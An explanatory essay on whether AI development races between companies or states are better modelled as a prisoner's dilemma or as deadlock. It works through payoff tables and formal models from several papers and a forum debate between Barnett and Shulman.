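# The deadlock objection to prisoner's dilemma accounts of AI racing

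## The prisoner's dilemma, deadlock and the objection

AI racing is when companies or countries develop advanced AI as fast as possible, sacrificing some safety, because each wants to stay ahead of the rest. The goal is usually artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could replace human thinking in most economic and military work. The alternative is restraint, which can mean slowing or pausing development, or accepting safety limits that make it slower. Most heads of the leading Western AI companies have said that losing control of such a system is a real danger, and they are still trying to build one.

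Commentators often explain this with the prisoner's dilemma, a standard example from game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide. On this account, every developer would prefer that all of them hold back, but none can risk holding back alone while a less careful rival takes the lead. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* (2026), an online essay by a philosophy teacher, summarizes the account as "We'd like to stop, you see, but we can't" and then rejects it. The essay quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who argued in 2024 that any arms control arrangement near superintelligence would be extremely unstable because the temptation to break out of it would be too great. If this account is right, the remedy is to enforce an agreement with monitoring and penalties that make it unprofitable to keep racing.

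The deadlock objection is that some developers would rather everyone raced than everyone held back, perhaps because they think the danger is small or care more about speed or winning. Enforcement would only bind these developers to an agreement they do not want.

Careful defenders of the standard account have long stated that it depends on what developers prefer. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, argued that market pressure, liability law and regulation give AI companies reasons to develop responsibly, but that these reasons seem weaker than in other industries and that competition can weaken them further. They called responsible development a collective action problem if AI companies would prefer levels of risk closer to what is best for society, and they believed that many would. The deadlock objection in effect denies that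 all the developers who matter have this preference.

### Two moves and four outcomes

The basic game has two players with two moves each. Textbooks such as W. W. Norton's *A Primer on Game Theory* call the moves cooperation and defection; for AI developers they are holding back and racing. This gives four possible outcomes. Both developers may hold back (mutual restraint), both may race (mutual racing), or either may race alone, which is unilateral racing for that developer and unilateral restraint for the other.

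A dominant strategy is a move that is best for a player whatever the other player does. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of moves where neither player can gain by changing only their own move.

Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the prisoner's dilemma in 1950 at RAND, an American research organisation, as Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) recount in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. In the story behind the name, the police question two suspects separately. If both keep quiet, both get a light sentence. If one informs on the other, the informer goes free and the silent one gets a heavy sentence. If both inform, both get a moderate sentence. Whatever the other does, each suspect does better by informing, so both inform, and both are worse off than if both had kept quiet.

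What makes a game a prisoner's dilemma, or some other game, is the order in which the players rank the four outcomes. From best to worst, the orders that matter most here are:

- Prisoner's dilemma: unilateral racing, mutual restraint, mutual racing, unilateral restraint.
- Deadlock: unilateral racing, mutual racing, mutual restraint, unilateral restraint.
- Stag hunt: mutual restraint, unilateral racing, mutual racing, unilateral restraint.

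Deadlock differs from the prisoner's dilemma only in the order of each developer's second- and third-ranked outcomes. The table scores each outcome from 3 (best) to 0 (worst), with developer A's score first in each cell. The deadlock half matches the example in *Other Dilemmas*, an introductory Stanford web page.

| | Prisoner's dilemma: B holds back | Prisoner's dilemma: B races | Deadlock: B holds back | Deadlock: B races |
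|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 | 1, 1 | 0, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, if developer B holds back, developer A gets 3 by racing and 2 by holding back. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is therefore dominant for A, and B reasons the same way, so both race and each scores 1. Each would score 2 if both held back. In deadlock, if B holds back, A gets 3 by racing and 1 by holding back. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is again dominant and both race, but each now scores 2 and would score only 1 if both held back.

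The stag hunt takes its name from a parable by Jean-Jacques Rousseau. Hunters will catch a stag if they all stay at their posts, but if any of them leaves to chase a rabbit, the stag escapes. Neither holding back nor racing is dominant for a developer with this ranking, because it does best by matching what it expects its rival to do. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are therefore both equilibria. Both developers prefer mutual restraint, but each needs to be confident that the other will hold back.

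Players may rank the outcomes differently. Suppose A ranks them as in a prisoner's dilemma and B ranks them as in deadlock. Racing is the dominant strategy for both, so both race, although A would prefer mutual restraint to mutual racing and B would not. This is one-sided deadlock, and much of the argument about AI depends on it, since nobody supposes that all the leading developers rank the outcomes the same way.

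### Why racing alone cannot settle the matter

An observer who sees two developers spending heavily and cutting short their safety tests learns that each expects to do better by racing, given what the other is doing. That is true in a prisoner's dilemma, in deadlock, in one-sided deadlock, and in a stag hunt between players who distrust each other. A faster race would not show which game they are playing either, because the games differ in how the players rank mutual restraint against another outcome, and mutual restraint has not happened.

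If two developers were offered an agreement that each trusted completely, both would sign in a prisoner's dilemma, neither would in deadlock, and only one would in one-sided deadlock. Nobody can run that test on real companies, so writers on both sides of the debate look for indirect evidence, such as whether developers lobby for limits that would bind all of them.

In theory, repeated play also affects the two games differently. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, players can sustain restraint by threatening to return to racing if the other side cheats. The threat works because both sides prefer mutual restraint to mutual racing. In deadlock, both prefer mutual racing, so the threat doesn't deter either side and repetition doesn't help sustain restraint.

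### The objection, step by step

The objection has three premises and a conclusion.

1. An agreement to hold back gives a developer something worth enforcing only if that developer prefers mutual restraint to mutual racing.
2. A developer may prefer mutual racing because it thinks that racing adds little danger, or because it values speed or victory more than the safety that restraint would buy.
3. At least some leading developers do prefer mutual racing, for one of these reasons or for both.
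4. Therefore an agreement to hold back offers those developers nothing to enforce, and what divides them from people who want restraint is a disagreement about risk or about values.

Premise 1 is close to a matter of definition, and few people would dispute premise 2. The objection therefore depends almost entirely on the claim that some leading developers have the deadlock ranking. Game theory cannot establish this claim, because it is about what particular people believe and want.

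The low-risk route to deadlock depends on the developer's catastrophe probability, which is its own estimate of the chance that racing ends in disaster for everyone, itself included. Below some level, called its deadlock threshold, the developer prefers mutual racing to mutual restraint. It is still in deadlock even if it badly underrates the danger, because it acts on what it believes. Strictly, its preference depends on how much it thinks restraint would reduce the danger. A developer that put the chance of catastrophe at 20 per cent whether or not everyone slowed down would have no safety reason to want a slowdown.

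A developer can have deadlock preferences because of its values, even if it thinks the risk is substantial. It might accept that risk because faster progress could save people who are now ill or old, or because it expects to win and wants what the winner gets. Evidence about danger may change the preferences of a developer that thinks the risk is low, but it is much less likely to sway one that already accepts the danger and thinks the benefits justify it.

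The objection does not imply that racing is a good idea, because it concerns only what developers could gain from an agreement among themselves. Developers can all prefer mutual racing while the public, which shares the risk, would prefer that they stopped. A government could still compel them to slow down, but it would be overriding their wishes rather than helping them do what they already wanted.

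### Oye and Wagner on suspecting deadlock first

The argument is older than the debate about AI. In *Explaining Cooperation under Anarchy*, the political scientist Kenneth Oye (1985) asked when states can cooperate without a world government to hold them to their promises. Oye held that this question arises only under two conditions. Each side must prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection, so that both can benefit from cooperating, and each must prefer defecting alone to cooperating alone, so that there is a temptation to cheat. The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt meet both conditions. So does chicken, the game in which two drivers speed towards each other. Chicken resembles the prisoner's dilemma except that mutual defection, the crash, is the worst outcome for each player. An AI developer playing chicken would rather lose the race than have both sides run it.

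Oye then described two kinds of situation outside this class. In harmony, nobody is tempted to cheat. Convinced free-traders, for example, keep their markets open whatever other countries do, so they need no treaty. In deadlock, there is no mutual benefit to secure. Oye argued that if "at least one actor" prefers mutual defection, coordinating policy cannot lead to mutual gain, and the word "cooperation" no longer applies. If the United States and the Soviet Union both preferred an arms race to arms control, conflict between them was inevitable. Oye also wrote that it was nonsense to speak of cooperation between a free-trader and a believer in national self-sufficiency.

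An agreement needs the consent of both sides, so one unwilling side is enough to prevent it. If a single AI developer has the deadlock ranking and is too important to leave out, it prevents a voluntary agreement among all the developers, even if every other developer wants one.

Oye also drew on Harrison Wagner's *The Theory of Games and the Problem of International Cooperation* (1983). Wagner argued against the view that much international conflict comes from the absence of a central authority rather than from governments' aggressive intentions. Supporters of that view illustrated it with the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt, but Wagner thought both games were usually inadequate for the purpose. Oye turned this into practical advice, using the medical school saying that on hearing hoofbeats, one should think of a horse before a zebra. He advised analysts who see conflict to suspect deadlock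 first, and only then ask why the parties failed to realise a common interest.

Similarly, in discussions of AI, the prisoner's dilemma account blames the situation for racing, and a developer can cite it in good faith as a reason to continue. If the developer is in deadlock, it races because of what its leaders believe and want, and others can fairly ask them to defend those beliefs and goals.

Conversely, an analyst who sees cooperation should suspect harmony before concluding that the parties overcame a temptation to cheat. If every developer signs a safety pledge it would have kept anyway, the signatures are no evidence that any of them would accept a limit that hurt its interests.

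Oye's advice to consider deadlock first depends on deadlock being common, just as doctors are told to think of horses before zebras because horses are more common. Oye didn't count how many conflicts turn out to be deadlocks, so a reader who thinks prisoner's dilemmas are common among arms races has no reason to start with deadlock. But the advice does establish that anyone who calls a conflict a prisoner's dilemma needs some evidence that the parties would prefer mutual cooperation to conflict, and the conflict itself is not that evidence.

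Oye also did not treat preferences as fixed. American negotiators in the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) tried to teach their Soviet counterparts the logic of mutual assured destruction, hoping to change how the Soviet side understood its interests. Oye also discussed linking issues, so that a side with nothing to gain from one bargain might gain from a larger one. "Inevitable" is therefore too strong as a forecast, because it applies only while the preference rankings and the bargain on offer stay the same.

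Anyone who claims deadlock always needs to specify what the developers would be agreeing to, because a developer that would refuse one form of restraint might accept another. James Fearon argued in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998) that problems of international cooperation typically have two linked phases. States first bargain over which deal to make, then face a problem like the prisoner's dilemma in enforcing it. A two-by-two table leaves out the bargaining because it gives "mutual restraint" a single fixed meaning.

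### The exchange between Barnett and Shulman

A particularly direct version of the objection, applied to AI racing, appeared in May 2025 on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site where many people concerned about AI risk write. In *What if we just…didn't build AGI?*, Nate Sharpe (2025) had argued that humanity should not build AGI until it is far more confident that it can do so safely. Sharpe listed forces behind the race, including commercial competition, money and military advantage, and concluded that they create "a powerful coordination problem". Sharpe wrote that everyone might privately agree that racing without strong safety guarantees is madness, but nobody wants to be the one urging caution while others surge ahead.

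Matthew Barnett, a researcher who had recently co-founded Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate ordinary work, denied that this was a coordination problem in the sense described. The comment began from a model by the economist Chad Jones, in which a social planner weighs faster growth in consumption against a higher one-time chance of extinction. In Barnett's telling, the planner speeds up until the next gain in growth is worth no more than the next rise in risk, and stops there. Barnett then gave three reasons for thinking that real developers face roughly the planner's choice:

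- An AI that destroyed the world would kill the engineers and investors who built it. They cannot push the harm onto outsiders as a factory pushes waste into a river.
- The main benefits, higher incomes and earlier medical advances, would spread well beyond the company that finished first.
- Founders and staff hold billions of dollars in shares that a catastrophe would wipe out.

Barnett argued that the cause of the apparent race between the companies is "epistemic, not game-theoretic". On this account, developers choose different speeds because they disagree about how much growth matters and how steeply risk rises with capability. The argument combines both routes to the deadlock objection. It attributes the pace of AI to ordinary disagreement over facts and values, not to a prisoner's dilemma that an agreement could resolve.

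Barnett's own views show how a person can arrive at that ranking. In earlier comments, Barnett wrote that supporting faster AI makes sense for anyone who thinks the chance of doom is low, or who doubts that delay would reduce it much. Barnett also gave weight to people now alive, including relatives who might die before AI-assisted medicine could help them. Barnett later called human extinction a credible but small risk and was happy to accept it in exchange for material progress. Barnett acknowledged standing to profit from AI but said that these views came before the company. So at least one person who builds AI for a living sincerely holds something like the deadlock ranking, though that does not tell us how the heads of the largest developers rank the outcomes.

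The appeal to Jones is a weak argument that no trap exists, because the planner in the model has no rival. The model can show what pace would be best for given beliefs and values, but not whether several competing developers would settle on that pace, which was the point in dispute.

Carl Shulman, co-author of an early formal model of AI racing, replied on this point. Shulman argued that a developer who fears extinction can reason that it will die just the same if a rival's AI causes the disaster, while only fast developers gain the rewards of controlling powerful AI. It therefore accepts a little more risk for a better chance of winning. Its rivals do the same, each comparing the risk it adds with the danger the others already pose, and the total can climb to a level that all of them consider very high. Shulman also disputed how widely the benefits would spread in the short run. A company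 whose models are months behind may lose money on every sale while its competitors earn margins of 50 per cent. Yet Shulman accepted part of the objection, agreeing that most AI companies and governments would not want an indefinite global ban even if coordination were easy, because they think the benefits of AI outweigh the downsides. But Shulman thought most company leaders who expect to build AGI would welcome a year or two for safety work.

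Barnett conceded in turn that a small lead can make the difference between bankruptcy and enormous profit, and that companies may take more risk because of it. But Barnett still doubted that the effect is large enough to make the best pace for society meaningfully slower than the actual one. That claim concerns what would be good for everyone, whereas deadlock concerns what the developers themselves prefer, so either could be true without the other.

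The model that Abraham and colleagues built for RAND helps to separate what is right in Barnett's case from what is not. Two countries each choose between a baseline strategy and an accelerated one that gives less priority to reducing risk, so restraint here means slower and safer development and not a halt. The country that reaches AGI first receives *A*, and the other receives a smaller amount, *B*. If both choose the same strategy, each has an even chance of being first. A country that holds back alone has a lower chance, *x*. If either country accelerates, both pay a cost *c*, the loser as much as the winner. The expected payoffs are:

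- mutual restraint: ½*A* + ½*B*
- mutual racing: ½*A* + ½*B* − *c*
- unilateral racing: (1 − *x*)*A* + *xB* − *c*
- unilateral restraint: *xA* + (1 − *x*)*B* − *c*

Suppose that *A* is 10, *B* is 2, *x* is one quarter and *c* is 1. Unilateral racing is then worth 7, mutual restraint 6, mutual racing 5 and unilateral restraint 3. This is a prisoner's dilemma even though the harm falls on everyone equally, as Barnett said extinction would. The dilemma arises whenever a country's expected gain from racing alone, (½ − *x*)(*A* − *B*), is greater than the shared cost, *c*.

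If *c* is instead −1, acceleration brings both countries a net gain, as it would if earlier cures and faster growth outweighed the added danger. The payoffs become 9 for unilateral racing, 7 for mutual racing, 6 for mutual restraint and 5 for unilateral restraint. The game is now deadlock, and both countries still accelerate. Abraham and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that *c* is greater than zero and that both countries perceive the risks and benefits in the same way. Their model can therefore be used to answer Barnett's point about shared harm, but not the claim that some developers see no net harm in racing.

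## Formal models: how low must the risk seem before mutual racing is preferred?

Abraham and colleagues represent all the danger of racing as one shared cost, *c*, so their model gives no probability of catastrophe at which a developer's ranking would change. The philosophy teacher's essay, which rejects the prisoner's dilemma account, contains a small model that does give one. Its players either race by building superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at almost everything) as fast as possible, or show restraint by not building it at all.

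### The two thresholds

If neither player builds, nothing happens and both score 0. If at least one builds, somebody gets there first, and the winner's AI decides the outcome for both. With probability *p*, the winner fails to control it and both players score *D*, a large negative number. Otherwise the winner scores *W* and the loser scores *L*. When both race, each has an even chance of winning. The expected payoffs are:

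- mutual restraint: 0
- unilateral racing: (1 − *p*)*W* + *pD*
- mutual racing: (1 − *p*)(*W* + *L*)/2 + *pD*
- unilateral restraint: (1 − *p*)*L* + *pD*

As long as winning is better than losing and catastrophe is not certain, a player does better under mutual racing than by restraining alone. A player that expects its rival to race will therefore race too, however bad *D* is. The type of game depends on how the mutual restraint payoff of 0 ranks among the other payoffs.

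A player prefers mutual racing to mutual restraint if (1 − *p*)(*W* + *L*)/2 is greater than *p*|*D*|, where |*D*| is the size of the catastrophic loss without its minus sign. Solving for *p* gives the deadlock threshold:

*p* < (*W* + *L*) / (*W* + *L* + 2|*D*|)

A player prefers mutual restraint to unilateral racing if *p*|*D*| is greater than (1 − *p*)*W*. That gives the threshold for a stag hunt:

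*p* > *W* / (*W* + |*D*|)

The essay argues from the stag hunt threshold and treats deadlock as a side case, so it does not report the deadlock formula, which is derived here from its payoffs. Between the two thresholds, the game is a prisoner's dilemma.

Suppose winning is worth 10, losing −2 and catastrophe −90. The deadlock threshold is then 8/188, or about 4.3 per cent, and the stag hunt threshold is 10 per cent. The table gives the payoffs at one probability in each range.

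| Catastrophe probability | Unilateral racing | Mutual restraint | Mutual racing | Unilateral restraint | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 8.0 | 0 | 2.1 | −3.8 | Deadlock |
| 7% | 3.0 | 0 | −2.6 | −8.2 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 15% | −5.0 | 0 | −10.1 | −15.2 | Stag hunt |

Developers would race whether they put the risk at 2 or 7 per cent, but only those who put it at 7 per cent would gain from an enforced agreement.

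The essay concludes that the AI race is probably a stag hunt. For anyone who thinks catastrophe is at least nine times as bad as winning is good, a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe is enough to make it one, and if catastrophe is 99 times as bad, 1 per cent is enough. The deadlock threshold also falls, to about 0.4 per cent with *D* at −990 and the other scores unchanged. But a developer that thought catastrophe only as bad as victory is good, with both at 10, would stay in deadlock up to almost 29 per cent. The threshold between wanting a race and feeling trapped in one therefore depends on how a person weighs the outcomes, and a low estimate of the risk does not by itself establish deadlock.

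The model also uses the same value of *p* whether one player builds or both do. If a two-way race is more dangerous than a lone project, the risk of the two-way race should be compared with the deadlock threshold. For example, a developer might put the risk at 3 per cent if only one side builds and 6 per cent if both race. With the scores above, racing alone is worth about 7.0 to it and mutual racing about −1.6, so it is in a prisoner's dilemma. But if asked about the danger of "building superintelligence", it might answer 3 per cent, which would make it look like a case of deadlock.

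### How bad it is to lose

The score for losing does not appear in the stag hunt threshold, but it largely determines whether deadlock is possible at all. If losing is worth −10, exactly as bad as winning is good, then *W* + *L* is zero and so is the deadlock threshold. An even chance of winning is then worth nothing on average, and any risk of catastrophe makes mutual racing worse than mutual restraint. The essay's main version assumes this symmetry, which is why deadlock turns up only when its author relaxes the assumption. A milder loss widens the deadlock range at the expense of the prisoner's dilemma:

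| Score for losing | Deadlock | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | never | below 10% | above 10% |
| −6 | below 2.2% | 2.2% to 10% | above 10% |
| −2 | below 4.3% | 4.3% to 10% | above 10% |
| 0 | below 5.3% | 5.3% to 10% | above 10% |
| 5 | below 7.7% | 7.7% to 10% | above 10% |

As the score for losing approaches the score for winning, the range of risk levels at which the game is a prisoner's dilemma shrinks to nothing. If both players would do equally well whoever won, neither has a private reason to be first, and they only have to decide whether the technology is worth its risk.

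This helps to locate the disagreement between Barnett and Shulman. Barnett's claim that the benefits of AI would spread widely amounts to a high value for *L*, and with a high *L* and a low *p* the model does give deadlock. Shulman's reply, that companies a few months behind may earn very little, lowers *L* and brings the dilemma back. The same reasoning has an awkward consequence for people who justify racing by saying that a rival's victory would be a disaster. The worse they think it would be to lose, the harder it is for them to be in deadlock, and the more they should value an agreement that kept both sides from building. (The even odds matter too, since a player that is likelier to win can be in deadlock when its rival is not.)

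### When the catastrophe cancels out

A player that expects its rival to race will race however large *D* is, because the catastrophe harms it either way. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, builds a theory on this feature. Two players choose when to deploy AGI. The first to deploy pays a fixed cost and takes most or all of the prize, but if the AI is misaligned (its goals conflict with human ones), both suffer the same loss. Because the expected loss is the same for the player that deploys and the player that waits, it does not affect either player's choice between deploying and waiting.

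Tan concludes that there is a "suicide region", in which players deploy even though they expect to be worse off. Suppose that the AI has a 90 per cent chance of being safe, deploying costs 1, the follower gets nothing and catastrophe costs 20. Deploying first beats following once the prize is worth more than about 1.1, but it has a positive expected value only once the prize is worth more than about 3.3. Between those values, a player deploys only because it would otherwise come second. If catastrophe costs 90, the region stretches from 1.1 to 11.1. In this model, a worse catastrophe does not deter deployment, but it widens the range of prizes for which deployment has a negative expected value.

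That is the opposite of deadlock in the suicide region, but not everywhere. Which game is being played also depends on the value of the outcome in which nobody deploys. If that outcome is worth 0 and each player has an even chance of being first, the example gives three games, and the catastrophe cancels in all of them. Prizes between 1.1 and 3.3 give a stag hunt, since neither player would want to deploy if it could count on the other to wait. Prizes from 3.3 to about 5.6 give a prisoner's dilemma, and any larger prize gives deadlock.

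Tan contrasts this with the model by Abraham and colleagues, in which countries choose before the race begins. In Tan's model the race is already under way, and each player assumes the other will accelerate. The cancellation is a good reason to doubt that fear alone will stop a developer whose rivals are racing, but it is no evidence about what that developer would do if all of them could stop together.

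### Models in which racing adds nothing to the prize

The one-shot model by Abraham and colleagues excludes deadlock because the two countries share the same total, *A* + *B*, whether or not they race, so racing together only adds the cost *c*. If *c* exceeds a country's expected gain from accelerating alone, the prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt, which Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game.

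Abraham and colleagues consider a negative *c* in their technical appendix but dismiss it as implausible, because it would mean that uncontrolled AGI brought a net benefit. That is reasonable if *c* stands only for harm. But people who want to go faster seldom say that uncontrolled AI would be good for them. They say that the danger is small and that having the benefits sooner is worth the risk. The one-shot model cannot represent a developer who objects to restraint mainly because of the delay, since the winner receives the same *A* no matter when AGI arrives.

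Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, use a similar method but reach a more hopeful conclusion. They ask whether a moratorium on superintelligence could be in a state's own interest. In their model, two states, a front-runner and a laggard, each choose to race or pause. A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss is worth less, and loss of control harms both states by an amount that may be greater than 1. The winner has a 15 per cent chance of losing control of its AI if it raced, and no chance if it paused.

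The authors divide the possible cases into four "worlds" according to which outcomes are stable:

- In safe harmony, both states pause.
- In trust, mutual pausing and mutual racing are both stable, as in a stag hunt.
- In subversion, the front-runner pauses and the laggard races.
- In preemption, the only stable outcome is that both race.

According to a footnote, preemption includes the prisoner's dilemma but is not identical to it. Deadlock also has mutual racing as its only stable outcome, so the rest of preemption could in principle be deadlock.

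Under the payoff formula in the appendix, lowering the risk does not make mutual racing better than mutual pausing. Let *V* be the value of a state's chances in a perfectly safe contest, which is its probability of winning plus the product of its probability of losing and the value of a safe loss, and let *K* be the cost of losing control. If both states pause, each expects *V*. If both race with a 15 per cent risk of losing control, each expects 0.85*V* − 0.15*K*. Mutual pausing is better by 0.15(*V* + *K*), which is positive for any state with some chance of winning, even if *K* is zero. At a 1 per cent risk, the difference would be smaller but still positive.

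For two evenly matched states, a winner-takes-all prize, little uncertainty about the technology and a *K* of 1, the formula gives about 0.57 for unilateral racing, 0.50 for mutual restraint, 0.28 for mutual racing and 0.06 for unilateral restraint. These values form an ordinary prisoner's dilemma. The other preemption cases are lopsided. If the front-runner has a 62 per cent chance of winning, for instance, and *K* is between roughly 1.0 and 2.2, the front-runner would pause if it knew that the laggard would too, but the laggard would race either way. Racing is then the only stable outcome, although both states would be better off if both paused.

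Deadlock is absent from the model because a pause does not reduce the total value available to the two states. They still get superintelligence, and it is safe. If a pause destroyed part of that value, through years of forgone growth or medical advances, mutual racing would become the better outcome in the evenly matched example once the loss exceeded 45 per cent. If *K* were zero, the threshold would be 15 per cent. Roussel and colleagues can therefore answer critics who say that states would like a moratorium but could never trust each other to keep it, though their model gives them no reply to a government that does not want one.

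### Earnings before AGI arrives

The conclusion changes in the repeated version of Abraham and colleagues' model. In each round the two countries choose a pace, and AGI may or may not arrive. If it does, the game ends with the payoffs of the one-shot model. If it does not, each country collects an interim return from its progress so far, such as income from AI products it can already sell, and the game continues.

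Let *H* be each side's return per round when both hold back and *R* its return when both race, and let *q* be the chance that a round passes without AGI. The expected number of such rounds is *q*/(1 − *q*). If both countries keep to one pace throughout, they can expect:

- mutual restraint: ½*A* + ½*B* + *Hq*/(1 − *q*)
- mutual racing: ½*A* + ½*B* − *c* + *Rq*/(1 − *q*)

Each side prefers mutual racing if:

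*q*(*R* − *H*) > (1 − *q*)*c*

For mutual racing to be preferred, the extra return from racing in each round, multiplied by the number of rounds expected before AGI, must exceed the shared harm from a dangerous AGI. If racing alone also earns at least as much per round as racing together, and racing together earns at least as much as being the only one to hold back, then racing is each side's best move whatever the other does, and the game is deadlock.

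A small extra return per round can be enough for deadlock. With a 10 per cent chance of AGI in each round, nine rounds can be expected to pass without it, so if *c* is 1, an extra return of 0.12 per round is enough. With a 50 per cent chance in each round, the extra return would have to be greater than 1. A developer that thinks AGI is far off expects many profitable rounds first, so the risk at the end weighs less in comparison.

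Abraham and colleagues draw the opposite lesson from the same arithmetic. They point out that if AGI is unlikely in any one round, countries can sustain restraint indefinitely as long as *H* is greater than *R*. Both statements are correct, and the outcome depends on which return is larger. Abraham and colleagues leave that open by allowing the interim returns to be any real numbers, so their objection to a negative *c* does not rule out deadlock in the repeated version.

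The relevant returns are those developers earn when they all move at the same speed. Evidence that the leading company earns far more than the one behind it shows that racing alone pays better than holding back alone. That is also true in a prisoner's dilemma, so it does not establish that *R* is greater than *H*. *R* exceeds *H* only if faster progress by everyone enlarges the market by more than it adds to everyone's costs. If each company spent heavily to take the same customers from the others, *R* could be well below *H*, and the companies might be relieved to slow down.

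### Speed as a benefit in itself

Modellers had found a region of this kind before the current generation of AI existed. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race among developers for supremacy in some area of AI. The developers copy whichever strategy earns more. Unsafe developers skip precautions and work *s* times as fast as safe ones, but a disaster wipes out their gains with probability *p*.

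When the final prize is close and much larger than any income along the way, the payoffs are simple. Score the result for two safe developers as 1 each. Two unsafe developers reach the prize *s* times sooner, so each earns (1 − *p*)*s* for the same amount of time. Both do better by being unsafe if:

*p* < 1 − 1/*s*

Han and colleagues call this the innovation zone and write that regulating unsafe behaviour there is potentially detrimental. An unsafe developer facing a safe one earns 2*s*(1 − *p*), and the safe one earns close to nothing, so the payoffs in this zone have the same ranking as in deadlock. If unsafe developers are one and a half times as fast, the zone extends to a disaster probability of 33 per cent. Han and colleagues call the next range the dilemma zone, where everyone would do better by being safe but unsafe behaviour spreads anyway. It extends to 1 − 1/(3*s*), or 78 per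 cent in the example. Between 67 and 78 per cent, the game is a stag hunt, because an unsafe developer no longer gains by racing against a safe one.

These thresholds are many times higher than the 4.3 per cent in the essay's model, mainly because developers lose so little in a disaster. In the main version, a disaster takes away the unsafe developer's own winnings and harms nobody else. The paper's supplement extends the damage to the other developers, which leaves the thresholds for a short race unchanged, but even then no developer loses more than it would have gained from the race. If a disaster also made each unsafe developer lose nine times what a safe one earns, the innovation zone would end at about 5 per cent instead of 33. The warning about regulation also has a narrow basis, because "social welfare" in this model is the developers' average payoff and excludes members of the public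 who might suffer from an accident.

When the prize is far away and income along the way matters more, Han and colleagues find a dilemma of the reverse kind. Developers can settle into safe behaviour although all of them would earn more by taking risks, and the authors suggest encouraging risk-taking there. That is not deadlock, since racing does not win out by itself, but it is another case in which the developers' common interest lies in going faster. (In a similar game that *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) put to laboratory use, a single round has deadlock payoffs, and the race as a whole becomes a dilemma only when the accumulated risk is above about 13 per cent.)

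The most developed treatment is *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026). Two firms continually choose how fast to improve their AI, from a complete pause to full speed. Safety research advances at a fixed fraction *g* of full speed. There is no danger until one firm's AI gets ahead of safety research. Once it does, there is a continuing risk of a disaster that ends both firms' profits, and the risk may grow with the gap. Restraint here means "pacing", in which both firms advance only as fast as safety research.

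A firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at a smaller rate β. When both race, each firm's profits grow at α − β. When both pace, they grow at only *g*(α − β). Pacing therefore costs each firm (1 − *g*)(α − β) in growth. Fudenberg and Koh summarise the danger of racing as an effective hazard, the constant rate of disaster that would make racing worth exactly what it is worth under the actual, changing risk. Both firms earn more from joint racing than from joint pacing if:

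effective hazard < (1 − *g*)(α − β)

This is a deadlock threshold, though the term does not appear in the paper. Suppose safety research moves at half of full speed, α is 30 per cent a year and β is 20 per cent. Profits grow at 10 per cent a year if both firms race and at 5 per cent if both pace, so both firms prefer mutual racing to mutual pacing when the effective hazard is below 5 per cent a year. Between 5 and 15 per cent, racing and pacing are both equilibria. Above 15 per cent, racing at all times is no longer an equilibrium.

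That list does not include a prisoner's dilemma in which the firms cannot escape racing, because each firm sees the other's progress at once. A firm that starts racing cannot build a lead before its rival responds, so it only turns joint pacing into joint racing. Fudenberg and Koh prove that, for a wide class of profit functions and a hazard below a certain ceiling, permanent pacing is possible if and only if each firm does at least as well from it as from joint racing. A single firm that prefers joint racing can therefore prevent permanent pacing, which expresses mathematically Oye's point about a single unwilling actor. When firms can hide their progress for a time, they are again tempted to cheat and pacing becomes harder to sustain, but below the deadlock threshold pacing fails however short the delay before rivals see that progress.

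This result gives the deadlock objection more weight than its supporters usually claim. If rivals can watch each other closely, the prisoner's dilemma is easier to solve than deadlock, and deadlock is the problem that remains. The result also suggests that faster safety research makes deadlock less likely, because firms that keep pace with it give up less growth.

The 5 per cent in the example is an annual rate, so the risk accumulates. At a constant 4 per cent a year, the chance of disaster within ten years is about one in three, yet the two firms would still rather race because they would lose only their future profits in a disaster. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to support if firms took any of the wider losses into account. An owner who expects to die in the disaster has a lower threshold than the firm in the model, so the 5 per cent figure is better as a description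 of a company that seeks only profit than as a prediction about the people who run one.

In both models, deadlock requires mutual racing to give the developers a larger combined payoff than mutual restraint would, before counting the risk. Pure rivalry over a fixed prize therefore cannot produce deadlock, however fierce it is. In the essay's model, deadlock disappears when losing is as bad as winning is good. In this one, the threshold shrinks to zero as β approaches α, where each firm's progress takes as much from its rival as it adds to itself.

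### An argument about the payoffs themselves

Models like these show what follows from a set of payoffs, and a critic can always dispute the payoffs. Two philosophers, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, do so on behalf of restraint. Their opponents hold that a powerful state should try to reach AGI first because it would gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough superiority to dominate every other state. They represent that view as a prisoner's dilemma and then revise its numbers in three steps:

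| | Unilateral racing | Mutual restraint | Mutual racing | Unilateral restraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supporters of racing | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| After counting the risks of a race | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| After doubting that the winner could dominate | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| After adding the benefits of cooperation | 3 | 5 | 1 | 0 |

Besides loss of control, the risks in the second row include misuse of an obedient AGI, a preventive war by a state that fears falling behind, and the erosion of nuclear deterrence if AI makes it easier to find an enemy's missiles and submarines. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also argue that speed undermines safety research directly. If AI develops twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study the systems at each level of ability. For the third row, they argue that a small lead may not be enough for domination and that rivals could steal a leading model or sabotage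 its development.

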